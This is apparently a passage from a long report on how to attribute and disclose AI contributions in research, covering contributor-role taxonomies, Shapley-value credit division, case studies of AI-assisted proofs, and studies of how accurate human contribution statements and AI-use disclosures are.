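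These are good reasons not to add roles, but weaker reasons not to add an optional AI column, which would leave all fourteen definitions unchanged. Publishers can already use the marks "lead", "equal" and "supporting", although these are not part of the standard, and an AI column could begin the same way.

Adding a field for AI contributions would still take work. The committee notes that older submission systems were not built to store contributor roles as structured data, and publishers that haven't managed to record the existing roles properly are unlikely to welcome another field. A sensible first version would include the tool's name and a few words about what it did, and leave out the rating until someone shows that people use it consistently.

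### Whether disclosure makes AI use responsible

Some researchers object to the whole approach. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* accepts that transparency is part of good research but denies that a declaration makes AI use responsible. It argues that GAIDeT treats disclosure as a sign of responsibility and so skips the question of whether researchers should use generative AI at all. Its concerns are the loss of research skills, the use of other people's work and labour without fair return, environmental damage, and the growing power of the companies that sell the models. It argues that a form each researcher completes in a few minutes makes these systemic problems look like individual ones.

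A commenter below the post replies that GAIDeT is infrastructure and "not an ethical manifesto". It records which tasks people delegated and leaves others to judge whether they should have. The commenter adds that GAIDeT is about research metadata, not water or climate, and that ethical discussions may remain purely theoretical without such a record.

The reply is right about what a checklist can do. A record of delegated tasks would be useful even to someone who wanted to ban delegating most of them. But GAIDeT's designers had promised more than a record. In their post on the same blog, they wrote that GAIDeT turns a generic statement into "a clear signal of responsible use", and only later that it cannot guarantee verification. The critics were answering the first claim, which is wrong because a researcher can truthfully declare that a model analysed the data and still have been careless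 in trusting the analysis.

The critics also object to the comparison GAIDeT's designers make between an AI declaration and a statement about funding or conflicts of interest. They argue that delegating a task to AI is a choice of method, so researchers should explain why they trusted a system whose workings they cannot inspect. This objection applies to every format in this section. Cwik (2026), in *Disclosure is not documentation*, makes a similar complaint about journal policies, arguing that disclosure alone rarely clarifies how researchers used the AI or evaluated its output.

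Caparelli Piochi's partial answer is that if nobody can explain a model's reasoning, the authors should be accountable for how they validated its output, for being honest about the limits of that validation, and for deciding to publish despite the remaining doubt. Okafor can't explain how Claude came to suggest driver changeovers, but she can report that its code gave the right answer for 50 journeys on one route. Readers can then decide whether that is enough to trust the code for the rest of the city.

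## Contributions that cannot be divided between people and AI systems

Okafor's bus study was easy to describe because she and Claude did different things. Other collaborations are harder to describe, for one of three reasons:

- The people and the AI system did separate parts of the work, but nobody recorded which.
- They both did the same part.
- The result depended on how their contributions combined, so it has no unique division into separate shares.

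"Developed with AI assistance" could describe any of these, although readers would draw different conclusions if they knew which one it was.

### Separate parts of the work

*Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding shortest routes through networks, acknowledges that two OpenAI models "assisted with the development of some proofs". The researchers presumably knew which proofs these were while working on them, but readers can't tell.

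A statement can be much more precise. According to *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), AI helped derive Theorem 2 but did not help prove Lemma 1 or design the main algorithms. The authors wrote the first four sections without AI and completely rewrote an AI draft of the fifth.

Even a long chain of tasks can be divided when each step was done by one party. For *What remains of the planar induced minor conjectures?* (2026), GPT-6-Astra found the proofs in Section 3, the authors drafted an account of them, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote them up from that draft, and the authors verified and polished the result. Only the write-up of Theorem 6.1 cannot be divided this way, because it began as the authors' sketch and went through "a few rounds of ping-pong" between two models and the authors.

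Teams can also record what each model did. *How rigid is maximum cardinality search?* (2026) credits a DeepSeek model with the core definitions and first proofs, Claude Opus 5.5 with planning and drafting the resubmission, and a Qwen model with repairing some proofs and supplying counterexamples. By contrast, Tian and Narayanan describe a paper on communication channels that names three models but does not list what each one did.

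### The same task done twice

In the graph theory paper *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (2026), the team first proved the main result without AI. They then gave three models a list of mathematical tools and asked for other ways to prove two of the lemmas. The published paper uses the models' suggestions for both, which the team adapted and wrote up themselves.

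AI suggested the published proof of one of these lemmas, but the theorem did not depend on AI. A reader who learned only about the suggestion might conclude that it did, so the team explains what they did first.

Two parties who reach a result separately can each deserve full credit. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the techniques look similar, though Anthropic's proof gives a stronger bound. Dividing credit for the theorem between the two companies would be odd. The same applies when a person and an AI system independently find the same error in a calculation. Authors should record both checks, because the second gives readers more reason to trust the result.

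### When the result depends on an interaction

Suppose Nina Falk, a chemist, is developing a test for fake malaria tablets and scores each version out of 100. She knows what counterfeiters tend to change, and an AI system can try thousands of ways to combine chemical measurements. Suppose also that we know how well each would have done without the other:

| Who works on the test | Score |
|---|---|
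| Neither | 0 |
| Falk alone | 20 |
| The AI system alone | 30 |
| Both together | 90 |

The separate scores add up to 50, so 40 of the 90 points can't be credited to Falk or the AI system alone. Measuring how much the score would fall without each of them doesn't divide the credit either. It would fall by 60 points without Falk and by 70 without the AI system. These losses add up to 130, more than the whole score, because both include the same 40 points.

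The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a standard way to divide such a total. It imagines that the collaborators join one at a time, credits each with the points gained on arrival, and averages over all possible orders:

- If Falk joins first, she gets 20 and the AI system gets the remaining 70.
- If the AI system joins first, it gets 30 and Falk gets the remaining 60.
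- Falk's average is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40, and the AI system's is (70 + 30) / 2 = 50.

Each of them keeps their solo score and receives half of the 40 points that needed both.

A good argument for this formula is that it is the only rule that divides the entire total, gives nothing to a participant who never adds anything, treats interchangeable participants alike, and, when two such problems are combined, gives each participant the sum of their shares in the two. But these are conditions for a fair division. They lead to an equal split of the 40 points because neither party could have produced any of them alone, not because each party produced 20. Another rule could divide the 90 points in proportion to the solo scores, which would give Falk 36 and the AI system 54. Both rules use the same facts about the project, so further investigation of what happened could not show which is correct.

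Real projects rarely have a table like Falk's. To fill it in, she would have to repeat the project without the AI system and without remembering what she learned the first time. Research by AI agents is easier to repeat, and alignment researchers have repeated it to test the value of human starting ideas.

Geneticists encountered a similar problem when they tried to divide a person's height between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, reprinted from 1974) illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we cannot use the volumes of mortar and brick to determine who contributed more. Lewontin concludes that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to assign quantities to the causes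 of a single event.

In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober compared such cases with forces in Newtonian physics. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, a physicist can calculate each force separately and work out how much it contributed to the acceleration. Some research tasks can be divided in the same way. If Falk labels 4,000 photographs of tablets and a model labels 6,000 to the same standard, she has done 40% of the labelling. Contributions to the design of her test cannot be divided like this because they have no common unit.

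The average effect of adding AI across many projects depends on which projects are in the sample, as Lewontin pointed out for genes and environments. In Falk's table, AI adds 30 points without an expert and 70 with one. If nine in ten projects have an expert, the average effect is 66 points, but if only one in ten does, it is 34. The average might help a funder decide whether to pay for AI access, but Falk's readers can't use it to work out how much of her test came from the AI system.

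### Percentages and what to write instead

Most papers do not have a score to divide. Tian and Narayanan argue that a percentage contribution has no stable meaning unless authors specify what they are measuring. Measuring by time, length of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance would give different answers, and some of these are largely matters of opinion. The contributions may also depend on one another. For example, a person may simplify a problem, which lets an AI system prove a lemma that the person then uses to finish the proof.

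R. Hollós similarly rejects an overall "AI share" because a correction to a concept, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final approval have no common scale. The reporting method Hollós developed for *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) instead lists human and AI contributions in two columns, with the decisive quotation from the exchange and a note on what the AI could have done better.

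A sentence such as "AI generated the main ideas and we checked them" distinguishes a "95% AI" paper from a "5% AI" paper as well as the percentages do, and it also tells readers what the AI did. A percentage is useful when the units are countable and comparable, as with Falk's photographs, and the authors state what they counted.

Tian and Narayanan advise authors to name distinct components, such as a lemma, construction or counterexample, where they can. A short lemma may deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle to a theorem. If the work is too intertwined to separate this way, authors should describe the roles of the people and the AI system across the whole paper, and still identify any decisive contribution that stands out.

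One paper may need both approaches. Tian and Narayanan discuss a case in which Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos proved an inequality by reducing it to a simpler one with three parameters. GPT models contributed substantially to the proof of the simpler inequality through long discussions with the mathematicians. The authors can describe the reduction separately, but they may not be able to divide the proof of the simpler inequality any further.

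Berner, Herr and Jorgensen (2026), in *Frame Properties of Effective Stationary Sequences*, tried to mark AI contributions result by result. They labelled one lemma "Proof drafted by ChatGPT-5.6, human-revised". The next theorem has no label, but its proof depends on that lemma, so someone who reads only the theorems could miss the AI's part in it. In a few other places, the authors finished arguments that the AI had begun but could not complete. They warn that they can't separate AI and human output perfectly, partly because their own revisions determined where one lemma ends and the next begins. The labels are still useful because they show which proofs began as AI drafts.

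The statement in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) comes closer to covering the whole paper. Its single author writes that AI tools affected every section and that Claude proposed and developed ideas "in discussion with the author". The author does not try to divide those discussions, but does identify one idea, graded closure, as their own, and two results from their earlier work that the project started from. Readers who want to build on the paper can see where some of it came from without relying on an invented percentage.

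### Two proofs from November 2026

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a way to compute one in time proportional to the size of the network without using randomness, which researchers had been trying to do for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (the model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer.

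This statement describes a fairly simple division of work, in which AI generated the main ideas and people checked and explained them, although it sounds more radical than most. Its vaguest word is "minimal". The intervention could have been the choice of problem, a hint about where to look or a rejected attempt, and even a brief hint can be decisive. One more sentence could have described the intervention. The simplified proof may also mix the AI's argument with the authors' improvements, which would make the exposition a joint contribution even though the main ideas are not.

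How much the authors contributed depends on what one values. The AI system apparently did nearly all of the work if the aim was only to find a correct algorithm, but the authors did much more of it if the aim was to give other researchers an algorithm they can understand and trust. Tian and Narayanan expect credit for verification and explanation to become more important as AI systems make more of the discoveries.

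The contributions are harder to divide in Levent Alpöge's account of his work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November and writes that he found it "working with Claude". He had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Among other things, it suggested how many times the proof should repeat a construction called a theta lift, a step he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

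Alpöge chose the direction and Claude suggested the number of repetitions, but that suggestion answered a question that arose from the approach they were already pursuing. Alpöge says that approach succeeded because of Claude's technical mastery. He can't know whether Claude would have found a proof without his guidance, or how far he would have got without Claude. His account therefore supports calling the work "joint", but not claiming that both were indispensable.

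The account is also provisional. Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics and paraphrases Claude's summaries for those parts. Claude also compiled the timeline. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The code establishes that the theorem is true, but it can't show who had which idea.

Other people have already divided the credit differently when mentioning the proof briefly. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge had got Anthropic's models to prove it. In the title, he credited only the models, jokingly calling them parrots. Four days later, he called the result Anthropic's proof. Such shorthand is normal in a blog, but a contribution statement should not leave readers to choose between Alpöge, Claude and Anthropic.

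Anthropic had used more careful wording in August for a paper on the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper names Claude as its author and credits Claude with both the argument and its verification. Jarred Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation". Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result, put it in context and "take responsibility for its communication". This separates the tasks well, although "guided" could again cover anything from an occasional prompt to the key idea. The wording about responsibility is weaker because it covers only the communication of the result, whereas OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its own AI-generated proofs.

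### Large collaborations and many copies of one model

Some scientific results had no clear division of credit long before scientists used AI agents. Levy's scientific models, whose history nobody can reconstruct, are one example. In 2014, the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Bryce Huebner and Quill Kukla described what they call radically collaborative research, in which the work is spread over many people with different expertise. They argue that such research creates a crisis of accountability, and that solving this crisis requires a model of the collaboration itself, including the interests and values that influence people's choices of method.

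Their proposal also suggests what to report about a team of AI agents. Authors can describe how the team worked instead of dividing the result among the agents. They can report what each agent received, whether the agents saw one another's results, and who or what decided which results to keep.

Listing every copy of a model as a separate contributor would also be pointless, and would distort any attempt to calculate shares. In July 2026, ChatGPT-5.6 resolved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a problem about networks, in response to a prompt that called for 64 subagents, which are copies that work on a task in parallel. Berner and colleagues used the prompt as a template but asked for only five or six.

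Suppose Falk, in the example, runs a second copy of the AI system, which only duplicates the first, so all the scores stay the same. If each copy counts as a separate participant, Falk's Shapley value rises from 40 to about 47, and the two copies share the remaining 43. With 64 copies, her value would be about 59. Because any copy can replace another, the copies get less credit and Falk gets more, even though she did nothing extra. Authors should therefore name the model once, however many copies they run.

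The number of copies still belongs in the methods section, as does the number of analyses an agent ran, because a reader who learned only about the successful attempt would overestimate the model's reliability. If the copies shared information, a failed attempt may also have helped by showing the others what to avoid.

The person who organizes the copies may deserve credit for that work. Tian and Narayanan observe that automated searches shift much of a researcher's effort towards designing the search and the tests that candidate solutions must pass. That design work would count as methodology in CRediT. But Berner and colleagues expect that people will no longer need to request subagents explicitly as models grow more autonomous. If a model decides to start 20 copies and assigns their tasks, authors should attribute that work to the model.

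### Wording for a joint contribution

Authors can begin by asking whether a complete transcript of the project would show who did what. If it would, they are missing a record and should say so rather than call the work inseparable. If the transcript would show only that each suggestion built on the previous one, the contribution is joint.

A useful note on a joint contribution explains where the work started, what each side brought to it, which decisive steps stand out and who checked the result. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends specifying which person is responsible for verifying each AI contribution, and this matters just as much when nobody can separate the contribution from a person's own work. Falk could write:

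> Methodology: Nina Falk and Claude Opus 5.5 (joint). Falk proposed the chemical traces to measure, and Claude proposed ways to combine the measurements. They revised the method together over about 30 exchanges, and we cannot divide the final version between them. Falk decided to test the coating separately, and Claude suggested the weighting formula. Falk tested the method on 200 tablets and is responsible for it.

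A list of roles would omit most of the detail about who contributed what. *Online Transportation via Shifted Geometric Scales* (2026) includes a yes-or-no checklist of AI activities, in which "coming up with the approach" is marked yes. According to the text below the checklist, the authors suggested which earlier method to improve and believed that one of its procedures could be adjusted, while ChatGPT had the new idea of minimizing a second quantity at the same time. "Jointly" would have been a better answer than yes or no.

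CRediT's optional mark "equal" isn't a substitute, because it makes a claim about amounts. A role list could instead use three short marks, each with a note:

| What happened | Mark | Example of a note |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts, but no record of who did which | Division not recorded | "Falk and Claude each wrote parts of the analysis code. We did not record which." |
| The same task, done separately | Independent | "Falk and Claude each checked the calculations without seeing the other's work." |
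| One result from an interaction | Joint | "Falk and Claude developed the method through repeated exchanges, as described above." |

Publishers could collect these marks as they collect "lead", "equal" and "supporting", without changing the fourteen roles. The database entry for a joint role should name every person and AI system that shared it, so that Falk's profile does not list the method as hers alone.

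## How accurate contribution statements about people are

A contribution statement is only as accurate as the authors' reports of their own work. Researchers have tested such reports about human work since at least 2001. They have found that authors are inconsistent and often disagree with their colleagues, although some of the most alarming figures are less worrying than they seem.

### What to compare a statement with

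Nobody films a research project from start to finish, so there is no perfect record to check a statement against. Researchers have used three substitutes:

| Comparison | What agreement suggests | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same author's later answers | The author answers consistently | People can repeat a mistake, or replace a wrong answer with a right one |
| Co-authors' answers | The team shares one account of the work | Colleagues may not have seen the work, or may have settled on a convenient account |
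| Traces of the work, such as code history | The named person left marks in the product | Ideas and supervision leave few marks, and one person may submit another's work |

A mismatch shows that two records differ, but not which of them is wrong. Sometimes neither is, because they measure different things.

### Authors who answered twice

The *Croatian Medical Journal* made the first two comparisons for 201 papers that it received between July 2001 and December 2002. Each paper's corresponding author, who deals with the journal for the team, filled in a checklist of 11 contributions for everyone in the byline. Four to six weeks later, all 919 authors, including the corresponding authors, filled in a blank copy about themselves.

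Of the 201 corresponding authors, 140 (69.7%) changed at least one answer about their own work. The list had 11 boxes, and if each answer had an independent 10% chance of changing, about 69% of authors (1 − 0.9¹¹) would change at least one. The rates for single items are therefore more informative. Only 4% of corresponding authors changed their answer about conceiving and designing the study, but 20% did so for drafting the paper and 23% for providing materials or patients.

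People are unlikely to forget within six weeks whether they drafted a paper. The researchers suspected that authors had adjusted their answers to look better, but acknowledged that their design could not distinguish this from poor memory. The task had also changed. Someone who wrote two paragraphs might tick "drafting" when answering alone, but leave it blank when filling in the form for a whole team, with the main writer's row just above.

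Corresponding authors disagreed with 498 of their 718 co-authors (69.4%) about at least one of the co-author's contributions. By the corresponding authors' account, 28.4% of the co-authors met the three criteria ICMJE then set for authorship, compared with 40.5% by the co-authors' own account. Self-promotion may explain part of the gap, but 48 of the 312 authors who qualified on the first form did not qualify by their own answers on the second.

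For 64 papers, nearly a third of the total, nobody qualified as an author according to the first form, not even the person who had filled it in. These papers presumably had real authors, so people probably left boxes blank for things they had done. Final approval of the manuscript is a likely example, since it takes only a moment and may not feel like a contribution. Almost half of the authors who missed exactly one criterion missed that one.

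### How the form changes the answers

The same journal ran two experiments that randomly assigned authors to different forms. *Author contributions to ecological publications* reports one, which compared an open question, a list of categories, and a checklist that made clear which contributions count towards authorship. In the other, 865 authors of 181 manuscripts either ticked boxes or rated each of their contributions from 0 (none) to 4 (full). The table shows how many authors did not meet ICMJE's authorship criteria on each form.

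| Experiment | Form | Authors who did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| First | Open question | 55% |
| First | List of categories | 63% |
| First | Checklist showing what counts towards authorship | 19% |
| Second | Tick boxes | 61% |
| Second | Ratings from 0 to 4 | 12% |

Authors presumably did much the same work whichever form they filled in, so most of these differences come from the forms. *Author contributions to ecological publications* suggests that the checklist encouraged people to give the answers the editors wanted. The ratings probably affected answers in a different way. For most items, about as many authors ticked the box as rated their contribution moderate or higher. People seem to leave a box blank when they did only a little, so a role missing from a tick-box statement does not mean the person did nothing.

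These experiments also affect how to read surveys of honorary authorship. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pools 15 surveys with a total of 5,111 respondents. Researchers reported their co-authors' contributions, and the survey teams compared the answers with ICMJE's criteria, which gave a pooled honorary authorship rate of 51%. Results varied far more between surveys than chance would explain, and in Croatia changing only the form lowered the rate from 63% to 19%. Honorary authorship is clearly common, but a figure like 51% includes people who did the work but did not report all of it.

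### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Applicants for two Canadian research scholarships have to estimate what percentage of the work they did on each of their publications, in steps of ten. *Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) analysed 46,910 of these estimates from 2016 to 2021. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors claimed 49%, for a total of 128%. On papers with three authors, the average claims were 77%, 41% and 37%, for a total of 155%.

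Donner and Vincent-Lamarre take this to confirm that people overestimate their share. They are probably right, since the applicants wanted money and knew that their co-authors were unlikely to see the form. But the 79% and the 49% mostly come from different papers, and nobody asked the other authors. People who apply for a highly competitive scholarship may also do more than the usual second author does. If so, the two averages could add up to more than 100% without anyone exaggerating.

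In *Many hands make overlooked work*, Schroeder, Caruso and Epley offer an explanation for over-claiming that does not require dishonesty. People pay more attention to their own contributions than to other people's, and in a larger group there is more of other people's work to overlook. As they predicted, over-claiming increased with the number of authors per article, which is unfortunate because readers most need contribution statements when teams are large.

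People can agree on who belongs in the byline and still disagree about who contributed most. *A Platform (Authorships.org) for the Objective Qualification and Order of Academic Authorship* describes six collaborators on a clinical study who each proposed an author order. All six agreed that everyone deserved authorship, but their agreement on the order was no better than chance. They later attributed this partly to misconceptions about how much their colleagues had done. The platform then produced an order that everybody accepted. This is a single case that the platform's developers chose to report, and the collaborators' acceptance of the order doesn't show that it was correct.

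### Traces in code and manuscripts

Code repositories can be used to check contribution statements without relying on anyone's memory. A repository records each change to the code, called a commit, and the account that submitted it. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked 138,596 articles to their repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They trained a program to match authors with GitHub accounts, because "J. Doe" in a byline may be "janed42" in a repository. They then focused on 19,900 articles with three to eleven authors, at least one citation, and no commits more than 90 days after publication.

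In 5,694 of these articles (28.6%), at least one contributor to the repository did not match any author. This figure overstates how many articles left out a coder. Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched accounts by hand: 39% clearly belonged to people outside the byline, 30.5% probably belonged to authors the program had failed to recognize, and the rest were unclear. Many of the confirmed outsiders had done little, and even the most active quarter of them accounted for only about 11% of commits.

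Leaving these people out of the byline may also have been correct. Someone who fixes a bug does not meet ICMJE's criteria for authorship and belongs in the acknowledgements. The study did not check acknowledgements or contribution statements. The data for checking contribution statements may already exist, because 6,090 of the linked articles come from PLOS, whose journals have used CRediT since 2016. A researcher could compare the people listed under "software" with the people who committed code.

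Many physicists and mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define macros, or personal shortcuts for symbols and phrases they use often. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) uses these macros to infer who helped write a paper. It compiles a list of each author's habitual macros from 1.6 million LaTeX files, then looks for them in papers written with others. The method produced an estimate of the writing contribution of at least one author in 730,914 papers.

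For example, in a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, the method attributes 40 of the macros to Lindner and 8 to Huber, which would give Lindner 83% of the writing. But Lindner had used 195 distinctive macros in earlier papers and Huber only 26. Someone with more than seven times as many distinctive macros will leave more of them in a paper even after writing only half of it. A coauthor who dictates a paragraph or rewrites the argument in plain words may leave none. A contribution statement that conflicts with such an estimate is therefore not necessarily wrong.

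### What statements add to author order

An accurate contribution statement can still tell readers little. In 2017, Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author order with contribution statements in about 12,000 articles and surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Author order and the statements often did not match, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*. Researchers used the statements to see which skills each person had contributed, but still relied on author order to judge how much each had done. Only a minority found the statements more useful than author order.

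The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* explains that guessing contributions from author order becomes more error-prone as teams grow. But order also reflects part of a contribution's value that contribution statements miss. Repositories support the usual reading of first authorship, at least for code. Brown and colleagues found commits by 69.8% of first authors, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors.

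Broad roles are part of the problem. *Method Reporting with Initials for Transparency (MeRIT) promotes more granularity and accountability* cites a survey of 30,770 papers with CRediT statements, in which 55% of authors held the methodology role. The papers had seven authors on average, so about four people per paper shared that role. MeRIT addresses this by putting each person's initials in the methods section, next to the specific task they did. CRediT's optional marks for degree of contribution could also help, but *Dragon Kill Points* notes that authors seldom use them.

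### Where the errors come from

Authors usually write the statement when they submit the paper, months or years after some of the work. A list of roles such as CRediT can help them remember who did what. Some researchers surveyed by Solen and colleagues said it reminded them of tasks their colleagues had taken on. But a list can't remind people of work they never knew about, so one person's account of a whole team's work is unreliable.

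Asking each author separately would reduce that problem but expose disagreements. Solen and colleagues declined to share their survey data partly because co-authors might discover that they held different views of who did what, and some participants worried greatly about anonymity. In Sauermann's survey, some respondents welcomed more detailed statements, while others feared that they would damage collaboration. A statement that every author approved may therefore be a compromise. Teams have good reasons to compromise, but readers cannot tell where they have done so.

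Rank affects what people are willing to challenge. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 18 of 479 respondents (3.8%) said that the last place in the author list had gone to the group's most senior member, who had not contributed to the study. About two-thirds agreed that a contribution statement does not prevent honorary authorship, since a team willing to add an undeserved name can also add an undeserved role beside it. Of the 147 people with German medical doctorates surveyed for *Who deserves credit, who receives credit?*, 34% felt that the author order on their dissertation papers did not match the relative contributions. They were judging their own cases, so some may have overlooked work by their seniors.

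Kusumegi, Acuña and Sano (2025), in *Dissecting the Gender Divide*, looked for the effects of status across seven PLOS journals by comparing authors with people thanked in the acknowledgements for the same broad kind of work. Women were more likely than men to appear in the acknowledgements instead of the byline, especially for investigation and analysis. When a highly cited researcher worked with a less-cited one, the highly cited one was more likely to be an author, regardless of gender.

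This fits the idea that status helps people get credit, but the comparison is loose. Kusumegi and colleagues sorted the acknowledgements by keywords, so a sentence thanking someone for "help" or "data" counted as investigation and analysis. Someone who helped for an afternoon could be put in the same category as an author who ran the experiments for a year. Even if the bias is real, part of the measured gap may reflect different amounts of work.

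Two honest people can also interpret a role differently. The US National Institutes of Health use CRediT to help settle authorship disputes among their own researchers. According to *Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool*, the parties to a dispute mark what each researcher contributed on a spreadsheet of all fourteen roles, which includes the official definitions to prevent misunderstandings. A team could do the same before submission, when a disagreement about "methodology" is still easy to resolve.

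### What carries over to AI contributions

People also write the statements about AI systems, so most of these weaknesses apply to those too. An author who forgets who drafted a paper can also forget which analysis a chatbot suggested. Tick boxes are a particular concern for AI disclosure. If people leave a box blank when their own contribution was small, they may do the same when they think the AI's was small, and two teams that used AI in the same way could then give opposite answers.

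A corresponding author may know even less about colleagues' AI use than about their other work, because it is easier to miss a co-author having a model write the statistics section at home than one spending a month in the laboratory. Each author should therefore report their own AI use instead of leaving it to whoever submits the paper.

These error rates do not apply to statements about AI systems. In Croatia, co-authors could correct the corresponding author's account by filling in their own forms, but an AI system has no independent standing to dispute what a statement says about it. Someone could ask the model what it did, but in a new conversation it would have to rely on whatever records that person supplied. Only the human co-authors can object, and an omission may suit all of them. A company that wants to advertise its model, however, has an incentive to overstate the model's contribution,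 so statements will not necessarily understate it.

AI models don't hold senior positions that they could use to claim credit, but differences in rank among the people involved can still make a contribution statement inaccurate. A doctoral student may hesitate to tell a supervisor who dislikes chatbots that one wrote half the code, or to correct a supervisor who credits a fashionable model with the student's own idea.

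AI systems can leave a fuller record of their work than people do, since a saved transcript contains every request and reply, whereas few research teams transcribe their informal conversations. But the indirect traces used in the studies of human work are less reliable when an AI system is involved. An agent that edits a LaTeX file may reuse the macros already in it, and a program that identifies writers by their macros would then credit the person the macros belong to. Similarly, if a student commits 600 lines that an agent wrote, the repository may show only the student's account. The agent's transcript would show where the lines came from, if the student kept it.

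## How complete and accurate AI disclosures are

Studies suggest that many authors who use AI don't report it, especially in journals, and that those who do report it mostly mention help with the wording. Researchers have counted disclosures, compared them with what readers want to know, and looked for signs of AI in papers that disclose none. The best test would be to compare a disclosure with a full transcript of the project, but apparently nobody has done this on a large scale.

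### Statements at two conferences

After their policy review and survey, Mohapatra and Pruthi audited authors' statements about AI use. They searched 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. They found 13,867 statements, in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. These percentages are not rates of AI use, because they include papers whose authors stated that they used no AI.

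The table lists some of the tasks in these statements and shows how necessary the 109 survey respondents thought it was to disclose each one, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Need for disclosure | ICLR statements | EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Translating the paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
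| Generating synthetic datasets | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |

Authors mostly disclose the AI uses that readers care about least, such as editing, but this doesn't prove that they hide the rest. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that editing may be more common because researchers consider it more acceptable. Their figures for synthetic data are also probably too low because of how they searched for disclosures. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told it to look for accounts of how authors prepared the manuscript and to skip AI use described only as part of the research method. A team that generated a dataset with a language model would normally say so in the methods section, where many venues want it.

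The statements also leave out details that readers want. Of the survey respondents, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements included this. Almost half of the ICLR statements listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, the detail respondents considered least necessary. Leaving out responsibility does little harm, since authors are responsible for their papers anyway. It matters more if authors don't say how they checked the AI output, which 62% of respondents wanted to know.

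One statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions that did not share authors. It says that a language model polished the text but had no part in the ideas, methods or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that such disclosures are "performative", meant to satisfy a policy without informing anyone. The statement may still be true of many of the 95 papers, since polishing is the most common use. Because it contains every detail that respondents wanted, a venue that checked only for completeness would have accepted all 95 disclosures.

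The survey's findings on what readers want come mainly from people early in their careers. The respondents' average age was under 27, and 70 of the 109 had at most three years of research experience. The labelling is more reliable. On a test set of 100 statements, Gemini's labels agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another. However, a task that appears in 2% of statements would turn up only about twice in such a test, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest tasks.

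ICLR made a section on AI use mandatory for 2027. In the 160 submissions sampled for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, no team reported working without AI. In 61 papers, authors reported only help with the text or similar tasks, such as literature search. In another 98, they reported help with code or research, or work by an agent. Authors may have used AI for more of their research than a year earlier, or they may have answered a more specific question, because the new rule lists tasks such as implementing methods and interpreting results.

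### Statements in journals

Disclosure is much rarer in journals. Two studies counted the AI use that authors declared when submitting papers to publishers that required disclosure. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covered 49 journals of the BMJ Group, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covered 13 journals of the JAMA Network.

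Other researchers searched published articles. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched articles from journals ranked in the top quarter of their fields. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) searched Web of Science, a large database of research articles. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million engineering articles.

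| Study | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing* | Engineering articles from 2025 | 3.7% |
| He and Bu | 75,172 articles published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Gray | About 2.6 million articles from 2024 | 0.06% |

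The lowest figures partly reflect where the researchers looked. He and Bu counted disclosures of writing help in the methods and acknowledgements, but Elsevier asks for a separate declaration before the references. *What Changed in Engineering Writing* counts such declarations, finds them concentrated at Elsevier, and concludes that its figure largely reflects where publishers ask for them. Rates are also rising. In the JAMA Network, declarations increased from 1.6% of submissions in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

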